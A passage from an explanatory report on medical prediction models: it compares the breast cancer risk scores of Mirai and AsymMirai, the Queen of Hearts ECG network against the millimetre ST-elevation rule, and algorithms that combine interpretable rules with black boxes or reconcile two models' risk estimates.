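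The AUC of 0.92 is fragile because it depends on only five women with cancer. Each counts for a fifth of it, so if one had ranked last instead of first, it would have fallen by 0.2. The main text also doesn't report Mirai's AUC on the same 183 patients, which might also have been 0.92 if those patients were easy to rank. Donnelly and colleagues tried grouping patients by how steady Mirai's scores were over time, but this didn't reliably identify the patients whom Mirai ranked well.

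*VMRA-MaR* uses the same 40% limit for a different purpose. If the largest difference stays in place, the program treats the region as persistently abnormal and gives it more weight. The Emory results are a reason for caution, since a stable location usually meant that nothing was happening. A radiologist would need to know whether the difference was growing as well as whether it had moved.

### One high score and one low score

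One of the Emory patients was a 60-year-old woman with implants in both breasts. AsymMirai rated her risk as moderate, while Mirai placed it at the 20th percentile. The red box showed that AsymMirai's score was higher because one image left out the right implant, which made the breasts look different when they weren't. A radiologist who saw this could discount AsymMirai's score and follow Mirai's. The woman did not develop cancer.

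The box can also reveal a mistake that both models make. AsymMirai gave a high risk to a 73-year-old woman because of poor positioning in one image, and Mirai put her at the 84th percentile. AsymMirai gave a moderate risk to a 65-year-old woman with harmless calcium deposits in both breasts, and Mirai put her at the 95th percentile. Neither woman developed cancer. Comparing the two scores would not have exposed these mistakes, but looking at the box might have.

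Donnelly and colleagues chose these patients without knowing Mirai's scores, but presented them as examples of errors, and an error is easier to explain once the outcome is known. Another woman had an implant in only one breast and a high score from AsymMirai. A radiologist might have attributed the score to the implant, but the box was on other tissue, and doctors found cancer in her right breast five years later. An experiment could measure how often radiologists would judge such boxes correctly in advance.

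The disagreement is harder to resolve when Mirai's score is high and AsymMirai's is low. Imagine a 52-year-old woman with a clear mammogram. Mirai gives her a five-year risk of 3%, which is high for her hospital, while Tyrer-Cuzick gives her 1.2% and AsymMirai puts her in its lowest quarter. AsymMirai's box helps little, because it marks the largest difference between breasts that hardly differ. Mirai's score may reflect something both breasts share, or a flaw in the images. Donnelly and colleagues can conclude only that local differences between the breasts don't fully explain Mirai's prediction in such cases.

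Tyrer-Cuzick can't settle the matter either, because it uses different information and its estimate could be low even if the image contains a real warning sign. The radiologist can check the quality of the images and the answers to the questionnaire. If both are sound, the 3% is worth taking seriously because image models have performed better on average. So AsymMirai is most useful as a check when its own score is the high one, because the radiologist can then examine the asymmetry that produced it.

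### What extra imaging costs and gains

If the doctor trusts the 3% estimate, the next step might be magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can find cancers that a mammogram misses. Out of 1,000 women like her, about 30 will develop cancer within five years if Mirai is right, and about 12 if Tyrer-Cuzick is. Scanning all of them would cost the same and produce a similar number of false alarms either way, but if Tyrer-Cuzick is right, there would be less than half as many cancers to find early.

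The WISDOM trial gives some idea of the burden of extra imaging. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, published by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues in December 2025, reported on 28,372 American women randomly assigned to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk. Women in the highest risk category alternated between a mammogram and an MRI scan every six months. They had about 66 biopsies per 1,000 women per year, compared with 12 for women at average risk. Extra imaging does not account for all of the difference, since women at higher risk also have more cancers to biopsy. Across the whole trial, there were almost four biopsies for every cancer.

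None of the women in the highest category had a cancer of stage IIB or above, which usually means a large tumour or one that has spread to lymph nodes. This is encouraging but weak evidence for MRI, because the category included only about 2% of the risk-based group, or roughly 280 women followed for about five years. At the annual group's rate, they would have had fewer than one such cancer on average, although their higher risk would raise that number.

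The main result is stronger. The risk-based group had 30 of these later-stage cancers per 100,000 women per year, and the annual group had 48. The trial's safety test was generous, because the results only had to rule out an increase of 50, more than the annual group's entire rate. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 40 fewer cancers to four more, so the risk-based schedule would have passed a much stricter test. It also reduced the number of mammograms, but not the number of biopsies, which the researchers had hoped would fall.

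WISDOM estimated risk from genes and a statistical model based on clinical risk factors, not from a neural network that reads images. Its results support matching screening to risk, but they don't show that Mirai or AsymMirai is accurate enough to do the matching.

### Image-based risk scores in clinics

Hospitals can already buy a model of this kind. On 30 May 2025 the FDA (2025) authorised Allix5, from the Boston company Clairity, to predict five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. The FDA requires makers of such software to test its ranking and calibration, report both for important subgroups, and show that the output stays consistent when patient positioning varies. It doesn't require the software to explain individual scores. Doctors must not use Allix5 as the sole basis for a decision, so they could pair it with a second model, though the FDA doesn't require this.

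FDA rules might make it difficult to add a red box that marks suspicious tissue. The FDA says the score must not guide the interpretation of the mammogram, and that doctors should consider it only after the radiologist has finished reading the images. A red box would prompt the radiologist to look again.

Implants are a problem for Allix5 too. Innolitics, which summarises FDA files, reports that Allix5's effectiveness was not demonstrated in women with breast implants. The AUC for this group was 0.73, with a wide confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.87.

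Clairity sells the model as Clairity Breast. When the first patient received a score in February 2026, Clairity (2026) described the format of the result as "calibrated, interpretable". A percentage is easy to read, but it doesn't show a doctor how the model calculated it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that DeepHealth announced FDA clearance in November for a rival product that reads 3D mammograms.

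Some women may receive their risk scores before a doctor has considered them. In October, WBUR's *AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk are heading straight to consumers* (2026) reported that one developer was marketing its analysis directly to the public. The FDA's order for Allix5 warns that patients may mistake a low risk for no risk and skip ordinary screening.

In April 2026 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, added image-based AI to its breast screening guidelines. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that a five-year risk of 1.7% or more now counts as increased risk and can lead to extra imaging. The imaginary 52-year-old is at increased risk by Mirai's estimate of 3%, but not by Tyrer-Cuzick's 1.2%. AsymMirai can't resolve this disagreement, because its score measures how much the breasts differ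 and would first have to be converted into a percentage and checked for calibration.

The WISDOM trial reserved regular MRI for women with a risk of at least 6% or a high-risk gene. A 52-year-old with a 3% risk would not have had MRI, and would have had a mammogram every two years unless her risk was among the highest 2.5% for her age.

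## Heart attacks on the electrocardiogram

A patient who arrives with chest pain may have a clot blocking one of the arteries that supply the heart. If so, heart muscle dies until blood flows again, so doctors have only minutes to decide whether to call in a team to open the artery. For decades they have based this decision largely on a simple rule that anyone can apply by measuring the electrocardiogram with a ruler. In tests, a neural network that reads the same electrocardiogram has found about twice as many blocked arteries as the rule.

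### The millimetre rule

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, known as leads. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike and then a rounded wave. The stretch between them, called the ST segment, normally lies close to the baseline, but a blocked artery often raises it in the leads that face the damaged muscle.

A tracing meets the rule if the ST segment is at least 1 mm above the baseline in two neighbouring leads. Leads V2 and V3, on the front of the chest, have higher thresholds: 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A tracing with 2.2 mm in both of these leads would therefore meet the rule for a 40-year-old man but not for a 39-year-old.

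Doctors call a heart attack that meets the rule a STEMI, short for ST-elevation myocardial infarction. These patients should have the blocked artery opened within two hours of first seeing medical staff. To open it, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries, injects dye so that the blockage shows on X-ray (an angiogram), and widens the artery with a balloon. Heart attack patients who don't meet the rule can often wait up to 24 hours.

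Some heart attack patients without ST elevation shouldn't wait for treatment. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 25% of these patients had a completely blocked artery. The standard leads give a poor view of the back of the heart, so a blockage there may not raise the ST segment in any lead. Early in an attack, the only sign may be an unusually large rounded wave after the spike.

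The rule also flags people whose arteries are open, because thickened heart muscle, faulty electrical conduction and some harmless variations can raise the ST segment. In 15% to 25% of emergency call-outs for a suspected STEMI, doctors found either no artery responsible or another cause for the ST elevation, according to earlier studies cited in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023).

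### A network trained to find blocked arteries

Herman and colleagues developed the network now known as Queen of Hearts, which the company Powerful Medical sells. They trained it on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks. The labels came from angiograms and the judgement of two ECG specialists, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers. The network could therefore learn any pattern associated with a blocked artery, whether or not the ST segment was raised.

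The network takes 2.5 seconds of tracing from each lead. Its first part, with about 60,000 weights, extracts features from each lead separately. The second part, with about 150,000, combines the features into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a chosen cut-off counts as positive. The network doesn't use the patient's age or sex, although the rule uses both. The company also supplies heatmaps, but these are post hoc explanations.

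Herman and colleagues tested the network on 2,222 other patients, from two American hospitals and a Belgian heart centre that had also supplied training data. They counted an artery as blocked if the angiogram showed little or no flow through the artery responsible for the symptoms and the patient had a rise in troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. They also counted arteries with better flow if doctors had opened them urgently. Doctors may have acted urgently because they saw ST elevation, which would make the rule look better than it is.

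Lindow and colleagues ran a larger test on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. They identified 467 blocked arteries from a national register of angiograms, the original reports and films, and troponin levels. The reviewers saw ECGs only for the 22 patients who had died within three days without an angiogram.

| | Sensitivity, 2023 test | Specificity, 2023 test | Sensitivity, Sweden | Specificity, Sweden |
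|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetre rule | 32.5% | 97.7% | 23% | 98% |
| Network | 80.6% | 93.7% | 52% | 99% |
| Two ECG specialists | 73.0% | 95.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the 2023 test, the network detected more blocked arteries than the rule but also gave more false alarms. With its cut-off raised to match the rule's specificity, it still detected 65.8%, about twice as many as the rule. Its similarity to the specialists is less impressive, because the specialists, Smith and Meyers, had labelled some of its training data.

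Both methods caught fewer blocked arteries in Sweden, probably because ambulance crews had already recognised the clearest cases and taken them straight to treatment. Lindow and colleagues used software to measure the ST segments. They note that software tends to measure less elevation than people do, so a doctor applying the rule by hand would probably have caught more blocked arteries and raised more false alarms.

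Lindow and colleagues narrowed the gap with a longer readable rule, which added more lead pairs and special criteria for patients with thickened heart muscle or conduction faults. This rule detected 41% of blocked arteries with a specificity of 95%. The network, with its cut-off lowered to 0.05, detected 64% with a specificity of 97%. Unlike in the pneumonia study, the black box was clearly more accurate.

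Three of the researchers, Robert Herman, Smith and Meyers, have a financial interest in the product because they own shares in Powerful Medical. Herman is also the company's chief medical officer. All three helped design and interpret the Swedish study. But public and charitable grants paid for the study, and the company ran the network without knowing which patients had blocked arteries.

### False alarms and delays

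The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) describes a study of 1,032 patients for whom staff had called in the emergency team. Healthcare in Europe's *ECG-reading AI better detects severe heart attacks in emergency setting* reports that 601 of them had the kind of heart attack the team treats. The network identified 553 of these from the first tracing, compared with 427 for standard triage.

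In Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025), which names Herman as the study's lead author, the false-positive rate falls from 41.8% to 7.9%. This seems to exaggerate the improvement, because 41.8% is the share of all patients in the study who turned out not to need the team (431 of 1,032). *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, gives specificities of 29% for standard triage and 81% for the network, which imply about 306 and 82 false alarms, or 30% and 8% of all patients.

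The difference is still large, but the review points out that the researchers ran the network afterwards, so nobody knows whether doctors would have cancelled those call-outs. The study also left out patients for whom nobody had called the team, and the network might have raised false alarms about some of them.

In the Swedish records, patients with a blocked artery waited a median of 2.3 hours between the ECG and the angiogram if they met the rule, and 13 hours if the rule missed the blockage.

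### Two kinds of disagreement

The Swedish counts make it possible to work out what happened to patients on whom the rule and the network disagreed.

| Rule | Network | Patients | Blocked arteries | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 149 | 100 | 67% |
| Negative | Positive | 331 | 143 | 43% |
| Positive | Negative | 462 | 7 | 1.5% |
| Negative | Negative | 23,569 | 217 | 0.9% |

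One of the 143 was a 68-year-old woman whose ST segments didn't meet the rule. A conventional ECG program suggested a harmless variation, but the network's output was 0.93. One of the seven was a 62-year-old man who met the rule. The network's output for him was 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5.

The network was right in 598 of the 793 disagreements, or 75%. It was right more than 98% of the time when only the rule was positive, but just 43% of the time when only the network was positive. A doctor who sided with whichever model was more often right in each kind of disagreement would send none of these 793 patients for emergency treatment, and would miss the woman and 149 others with blocked arteries. To do better, the doctor has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

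### The treatment threshold

Let p be the chance that a patient's artery is blocked. Let H be the harm of sending someone for an emergency procedure they don't need, and M the harm of making someone with a blocked artery wait. If doctors send every patient with this value of p, the average harm is (1 − p)H. If they send none, it is pM. Sending them does less harm when

pM > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

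p > H / (H + M)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed blockage does 19 times as much harm as a needless procedure. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Patients with only a positive network result have a 43% chance of a blockage, far above the threshold, and patients with only a positive rule result have a 1.5% chance, below it. The doctor should follow the network in both cases, even though most patients in the first group have no blockage.

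This conclusion doesn't depend much on the number 19. Following the network in both kinds of disagreement does the least harm as long as a missed blockage is between 1.3 and 65 times as harmful as a needless procedure. Above 65, it would be better to send everyone whom either method flags. The upper figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven patients, but even with twice as many, the chance of a blockage would be 3%, still below the 5% threshold.

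The same harms can be used to compare whole policies. Count a needless procedure as one unit and a missed blockage as 19:

| Who goes for emergency treatment | Needless procedures | Missed blockages | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who meet the rule | 504 | 360 | 7,344 |
| Patients the network flags at 0.5 | 237 | 224 | 4,493 |
| Patients flagged by either | 692 | 217 | 4,815 |
| Patients the network flags at 0.05 | 818 | 167 | 3,991 |

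Adding the rule to the network does more harm than good here, because it finds seven more blockages but leads to 455 needless procedures. Lowering the network's cut-off works better. Of the 638 patients with outputs between 0.05 and 0.5, 57 (9%) had a blocked artery. That rate is above the 5% threshold, but the network's standard cut-off classes these patients as negative. A hospital that has the numerical output can therefore make a better decision than one that has only a yes or no.

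These totals treat the rule as if doctors always followed it. Lindow and colleagues say that most of the Swedish patients who met the rule but had no blocked artery did not get emergency treatment, and that this was usually the right decision. So in practice the network would prevent far fewer than 455 unnecessary procedures. The network's false alarms may also do less harm than the table suggests. Of the 237 patients it wrongly flagged, 133 were having a heart attack without a blocked artery, and many of them would have needed an angiogram soon anyway.

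The Swedish percentages also don't apply everywhere. NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack* reports on 1,490 patients in Bolzano, Italy, who had suspected heart problems but no ST elevation. An AI program, which the report doesn't name, flagged 108 of them, and 91 of those (84%) had a blocked artery. In Sweden, 43% of the patients flagged only by the network had one. Much of the difference comes from blockages being more common in Bolzano, where 8% of the patients had one, compared with 1.5% of the Swedish patients who didn't meet the rule.

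### Why the two results can't be multiplied

A doctor who had only the published sensitivity and specificity of each method might try to combine their results with Bayes' rule. The doctor would start with the odds of a blockage before any test, which were 467 to 24,044 in Sweden, or about 0.019, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each test result. This ratio is the result's frequency in people with a blockage divided by its frequency in people without one.

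Meeting the rule has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and a negative network result has one of about 0.48. For a patient with both, the calculation is

0.019 × 11 × 0.48 ≈ 0.10

Odds of 0.10 correspond to a chance of about 9%, but the true figure was 1.5%. With a threshold of 5%, this mistake would send the patient for a needless emergency procedure. For patients with two positive results, the same method gives 92% instead of 67%.

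Multiplying works only if the two tests' errors are independent, given whether the artery is blocked. The rule and the network use the same tracing, so the network's output already reflects much of the information in the ST segment. A harmless rise in the ST segment can also cause a false alarm in both. They shared 49 false alarms in Sweden, whereas independent tests with the same error rates would have shared about five.

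The correct calculation uses the rule's likelihood ratio among patients with the same network result. Among patients the network classed as negative, 3.1% of those with a blockage met the rule, compared with 1.9% of those without one. The ratio is about 1.6, not 11, so ST elevation adds little evidence of a blockage once the doctor knows that the network's result is negative.

An ultrasound of the heart could add more, because it doesn't depend on the tracing and shows whether part of the muscle has stopped moving properly. The ultrasound and the ECG would still not be fully independent, since a small area of damage may be hard to detect on both. If the patient is stable, a second ECG a few minutes later may also help by showing whether the pattern is changing.

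### What randomised trials have found

The calculation assumes that faster treatment helps patients whose blockages the rule misses. This is plausible, and M needs to be only 1.3 times H to justify treating the Swedish patients flagged by the network alone. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because patients treated late may differ from those treated early in other ways.

The ARISE trial in Taiwan randomly assigned patients to care with or without alerts from a different network. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, it included 43,234 patients, and the median time from arrival to balloon treatment was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 minutes without them. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* cautions that these times came from only 145 patients. Because the network looked for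 STEMIs, the trial shows that alerts can speed up treatment for patients who already qualify for it, but it does not show that other patients benefit.

DIFOCCULT-3 addresses the question more directly. Cardiologists treated its 6,007 patients either by following the usual ST-elevation approach or by actively looking for a blocked artery, using their own judgement, AI-assisted ECGs and ultrasound. Powerful Medical reported in October 2025 that patients with a blocked artery but no typical ST elevation had it opened nearly five hours sooner under the new approach. Results on deaths and readmissions after a year were still to come.

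*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports that, among the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation, looking for blockages caught 63.7% of the blockages with a specificity of 79.9%, while the guidelines' high-risk criteria caught 7.1% with a specificity of 96.4%. Some counts in the abstract don't match its percentages, so these figures are best treated as approximate. The trial also can't separate the network's contribution from that of the ultrasound or of doctors looking harder.

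### Replacing the rule or adding to it

In the title of a 2021 article, Aslanger, Meyers, Smith and a colleague argued that the division into heart attacks with and without ST elevation "needs to be replaced" (the article is listed in Syfrah's copy of the DIFOCCULT-3 registry entry). They would classify patients by whether an artery is blocked, since emergency treatment is meant to fix the blockage. Classifying patients this way doesn't require following the network's output, which was one of several sources of evidence in DIFOCCULT-3.

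Other cardiologists want to keep the rule and add to it. Federico Nani, who presented the Bolzano results, called AI a "valuable addition" to existing tools. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, says that looking for blockages should complement rather than replace the current approach. Looking for blockages may cause more false alarms, researchers don't agree on what counts as a blockage, and nobody has shown that finding these patients earlier improves their outcomes.

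The Swedish figures support adding the network more strongly than they support keeping the rule as a check on it. The network identified many patients whom the rule missed, but the rule rarely identified anyone whom the network missed. The rule could still be useful when the network is unavailable or fails on a new ECG machine, and a doctor can explain the rule to a colleague by phone.

Current guidelines keep the rule but allow exceptions. Milzi, Landi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of guidelines-directed very-high-risk criteria in the identification and management*, explain that the 2023 European and 2025 American guidelines recommend immediate treatment even without ST elevation if the patient has continuing pain, a dangerous heart rhythm, unstable circulation or acute heart failure. The European guidelines also include repeated ECG changes as a reason for immediate treatment.

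These exceptions are a poor way to find blocked arteries. Among 2,979 patients who didn't meet the rule but later had an artery opened, the European criteria covered 58.1% of those with a blockage and 51.7% of those without one. The American criteria covered 24.1% and 11.6%, respectively. Only 3.6% of the patients with a blockage had it opened within two hours, but doctors treated them before these guidelines came out.

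In September 2026 the US FDA authorised Queen of Hearts. Powerful Medical (2026) says it is meant to identify suspicious ECGs and urgently notify clinicians, who still decide whether to call in the team. A second randomised trial is testing this kind of use in patients who don't meet the rule. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers will measure whether AI-assisted reading leads to earlier treatment and less heart damage.

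## Algorithms that divide cases between two models or correct both

In the Swedish emergency departments, the millimetre rule and the neural network would have given different answers for 793 patients. Computer scientists have developed two kinds of algorithm that could spare doctors from settling such conflicts one by one. Hybrid models send each case to only one of the two models, so each case gets a single answer. Reconciliation uses the models' disagreements and the patients' outcomes to correct both models until they nearly agree.

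### Short rules in front of a black box

A black-box model can be more accurate than an interpretable one overall but not for every kind of case. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) look for the cases in which a few simple rules are about as accurate as the black box, and use the rules for those.

Their program starts with a finished black box and builds two short sets of rules to go in front of it. Anyone who meets a rule in the first set gets "yes". Anyone who meets a rule only in the second set gets "no". Everyone else goes to the black box. The program needs the black box's answers on past cases but not its inner workings, so a company could take part without revealing its model.

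The program looks for the rules that make this total as small as possible:

error + a × (number of conditions) − b × (transparency share)

The error is the share of all cases that the combination gets wrong, whether a rule or the black box gave the answer. A condition is a single test, such as "age over 75". The constant a sets the penalty for complexity, and b sets the value of readable answers. If b is 0.1, the program allows one extra error per 100 cases to move 10 more of those cases from the black box to the rules.

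Wang and Lin tried this on a survey of 4,023 young people, predicting delinquency from their exposure to violence. A black box of boosted trees was right 90.4% of the time. Two rules with seven conditions between them answered 80.0% of the test cases, and the combination of rules and black box was right 90.6% of the time. If a is 0.005 and b is 0.1, the total is 0.096 for the black box alone and 0.094 + (0.005 × 7) − (0.1 × 0.80) = 0.049 for the combination, so the program would select the combination.

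No computer can check every possible set of rules, because even 100 candidate rules form more than 10³⁰ sets. The program first builds candidate rules from conditions that often occur together and discards any rule that covers too few cases to justify its number of conditions. It then starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. At each step, it randomly chooses whether to aim for fewer errors, fewer conditions or a larger transparency share. To reduce errors, it picks a case that the combination got wrong. If a rule gave the wrong answer, the program removes that rule or adds one that overrides it. If the black box gave the wrong answer, the program adds a rule that answers the case correctly, since it can't change the black box. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the total worse, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

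The error can't be less than 0 and the transparency share can't be more than 1, so once the program has found a set with a total of L, any better set can have at most (L + b)/a conditions. If L is 0.049, the limit is 29, and the program doesn't need to try longer sets. The search is still partly random, so it may miss the best set.

### What the rules cost in accuracy

Different values of a and b produce different combinations of the two models. Wang and Lin plot each combination's accuracy against its transparency share, giving a curve from the black box alone, at 0%, to an interpretable model alone, at 100%. In the survey of young people, accuracy rose slightly up to a share of about 80% and then dropped quickly. The rise of 0.2 percentage points means little, because it is about two people in a test set of roughly 800. But the rules took over most of the cases with no measurable loss of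 accuracy.

The other results were mixed. When the task was to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000, two rules answered 71.6% of cases. The rules and the black box together were 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. On data about shopping coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules answered more cases.

None of these datasets is medical, but *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) reports tests of a similar method on two that are. This method uses weighted sums instead of rules and can handle more than two possible answers. It trains one short sum for each answer. If the highest-scoring answer leads every other answer by a set margin, the method gives that answer. Otherwise it sends the case to the black box. Suppose a sick child scores 2.1 for respiratory infection, 1.4 for fever and less for everything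 else. The lead is 0.7, so the method answers "respiratory infection" if the margin is 0.5 but uses the black box if the margin is 1.

Training minimises the sum of three penalties, for errors, wide margins and large weights. Smaller margins give a larger transparency share. Because the problem is convex, a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Standard methods can therefore get as close as needed to the best solution, which is an advantage over the random search for rules.

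One of the medical datasets came from an Indian government survey of nine states with high rates of maternal and infant death. The task was to predict whether a child under five had diarrhoea, a respiratory infection, a fever, some other illness or none. A random forest alone was right 66.0% of the time. When the weighted sums classified 77.7% of the cases and the forest classified the rest, accuracy was 66.4%. Ordinary decision trees scored 62% or 63% and were much longer.

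These percentages don't apply to Indian children in general, because the researchers balanced the data by removing cases with the most common answer and repeating cases with rarer ones. Results were less encouraging on the second medical dataset, which held 9,172 records of patients tested for thyroid disease. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the sums decided more of the cases.

Readable weights can also mislead. In the Indian data, starting animal or formula milk late raised a child's score for respiratory infection. Rafique and colleagues give the example of a child who started at 25 months, compared with an average of 4.3. That child must have been at least 25 months old when surveyed, so the weight may partly reflect age. As with asthma and pneumonia, a doctor can see what the model adds up but still has to work out why the pattern exists.

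### Letting the user choose

In both these methods, the designer decides in advance which cases go to which model. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) leaves that choice to the user. Its "companion rule list" puts the most accurate rules first. When a rule covers a case, the user can accept the rule's prediction or use the black box's instead.

In the credit example, the first rule covers 40% of applicants and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points if users always follow it. The first two rules cover 70% and lower accuracy by 0.3 points, while the full list covers everyone and lowers it by 2.8 points. A bank might stop after two rules, because most of the loss of accuracy comes from the remaining 30% of applicants.

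The designer doesn't know where users will stop, so the program tries to make the whole curve high. If the first m rules have a transparency share of T(m), and the combination has an accuracy of A(m) when users follow those rules, the area under the curve is the sum over all the rules of

½ × (A(m) + A(m − 1)) × (T(m) − T(m − 1))

If the black box in the credit example is 75% accurate, the area is 0.744. This is the average accuracy when users are equally likely to want any transparency share. The program maximises the area minus a penalty for each rule.

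Pan and colleagues compared their companion lists with lists from CORELS, which produced the three rules for Florida, and from another program. Both programs ignore the black box during training. On Messidor, a medical dataset with 1,151 records, the companion list had an area of 0.688, compared with 0.682 for CORELS and 0.669 for the other program. The results varied by about 0.02 between rounds of testing, so the lead over CORELS could be due to chance. The companion lists had a clearer advantage on some of the larger datasets.

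The area assumes that users follow the list in order and stop at some point. A user who chooses case by case could follow a rule when it gives the answer they want and use the black box when it doesn't. Accuracy would then depend on the user's motives, so the curve couldn't predict it.

### How much accuracy people would give up

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 154 people about this choice. Each person saw 12 of 18 questions about predicting income, credit or reoffending. Each question showed a companion rule and a black box, with their estimated accuracies, and asked which one the person would use. The researchers removed ten people who failed attention checks. Most of the rest were students of computer science or business, and the average age was 28.

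About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. At a loss of 5%, about another 20% of them stopped accepting it, but at least 30% chose the rule even at a loss of 25%. These losses are relative, so if the black box were right 90% of the time, the rule would be right 86.4% of the time at a 4% loss and 67.5% at a 25% loss.

The survey is good evidence that people differ widely, which is the researchers' main argument for leaving the choice to users. The exact percentages are less reliable. Each question got only about 96 answers, and the rules differed in more than accuracy, so participants may have rejected some because they looked implausible. Wrong choices also had no consequences. No question was about medicine, and a student who accepts a 25% loss when predicting someone's income might not accept it when predicting their own cancer.

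### Hard cases left to the black box

Dividing the cases between two models seems to explain predictions where people need explanations least. A doctor rarely needs help with a patient whose risk is obvious. Rafique and colleagues say their method leaves the "more difficult area" to the black box because a linear model makes most of its mistakes there. A transparency share of 80% may therefore overstate the benefit, since the other 20% could include most of the patients whose doctors want to see the reasoning.

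Pan and colleagues' companion list for the survey of young people shows how large this difference can be:

| Rule that covers the person | Share of people | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

If a user follows only the first rule, the black box handles the remaining 16% of people. It is correct for 69% of them, compared with 93% of the people the rule covers, so the answers that aren't readable are also wrong most often.

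Wang and Lin's results suggest that these cases go to the black box because it handles them better. In the table, the fourth rule would do little better than a coin toss for the people it covers, while the black box is right 71% of the time. Without the black box, these people's predictions would be interpretable but considerably less accurate.

Wang and Lin also suggest adding a post hoc explanation to the black box's answers, but that explanation may not match what the black box computed. The division is better used to flag cases for human review. If a hospital knows that the rules don't cover 20% of its cases, it can have a specialist review those and spend less time on the rest. The black box would still make a prediction for the cases under review, but the specialist would make the final decision.

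Doctors should also read the rules for the easy cases before anyone uses them, which is practical when there are only two. A program like Wang and Lin's could have chosen the rule about asthma, because it was accurate on the pneumonia records. The first rule in the table probably contains a misprint, which a reader can spot without any data. As printed, the rule applies only to young people who have been attacked with a weapon, which can hardly be true of 84% of them.

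The programs also weight all errors equally, so a hospital deciding which patients to send home would have to give more weight to deaths the model failed to predict, as the pneumonia researchers did.

### Two risk estimates and one observed rate

A hybrid model gives each patient one answer, so nobody learns from cases in which the two models would have disagreed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents a procedure called Reconcile that uses those cases to improve both models. The procedure works with risk estimates rather than yes/no answers.

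Nobody can observe one patient's risk, because the patient either has a heart attack or doesn't. But a hospital can count how many people in a large group have one, and compare this with a model's average prediction for the group. Reconcile repeats the following steps:

1. Collect the patients for whom the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, ε. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share, α, of all patients.
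2. Separate the patients to whom the first model gives the higher risk from those to whom the second does.
3. In each of these groups, compare each model's average prediction with the share of patients who had the outcome.
4. Choose the model and group with the largest error, taking into account both the gap and the size of the group. Shift that model's estimate by the gap for everyone in the group.

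The second step prevents disagreements between the models from cancelling out. If one model estimates 10% for one patient and 40% for another, and the other model estimates the reverse, both average 25% even though they disagree about both patients.

Once the groups are separate, at least one model must be wrong. If the second model's estimate is higher than the first's by more than ε for every patient in a group, its average for that group is also higher by more than ε. The observed rate is a single number, so it can't be within ε/2 of both averages.

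For example, suppose that the second model gives a much higher risk of heart attack than the first for 400 of 10,000 patients. For these 400, the first model's predictions average 0.10 and the second's average 0.35. In this group, 120 patients have a heart attack, a rate of 0.30. The first model's average is too low by 0.20 and the second's is too high by 0.05, so the program adds 0.20 to the first model's estimate for each of the 400.

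### Why the error falls and the process stops

Reconcile measures accuracy by the mean squared error, also called the Brier score. Let y be 1 if a patient has a heart attack and 0 if not, and let f be the predicted risk. The patient's squared error is (f − y)². If g is the gap between the observed rate and the model's average prediction in the group, the shift reduces this patient's squared error by

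(f − y)² − (f + g − y)² = 2g(y − f) − g²

For some patients this is negative, meaning that their prediction gets worse. But the average of y − f over the group is g, by definition, so the average reduction is 2g² − g² = g². For all patients together, the mean squared error falls by

(the group's share of patients) × g²

In the example, correcting the first model lowers its mean squared error by 0.04 × 0.20² = 0.0016. If the model gave all 400 patients exactly 0.10, their mean squared error was 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. Changing the prediction to 0.30 reduces it to 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The error falls by 0.04 for 4% of the patients, or 0.0016 overall. Correcting the second model would have lowered its error by only 0.0001.

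After the shift, the two averages are 0.30 and 0.35, but some patients' estimates may still conflict. A patient whose estimates were 0.05 and 0.45 now has 0.25 and 0.45. If ε is 0.1, the program collects this patient again in the next round.

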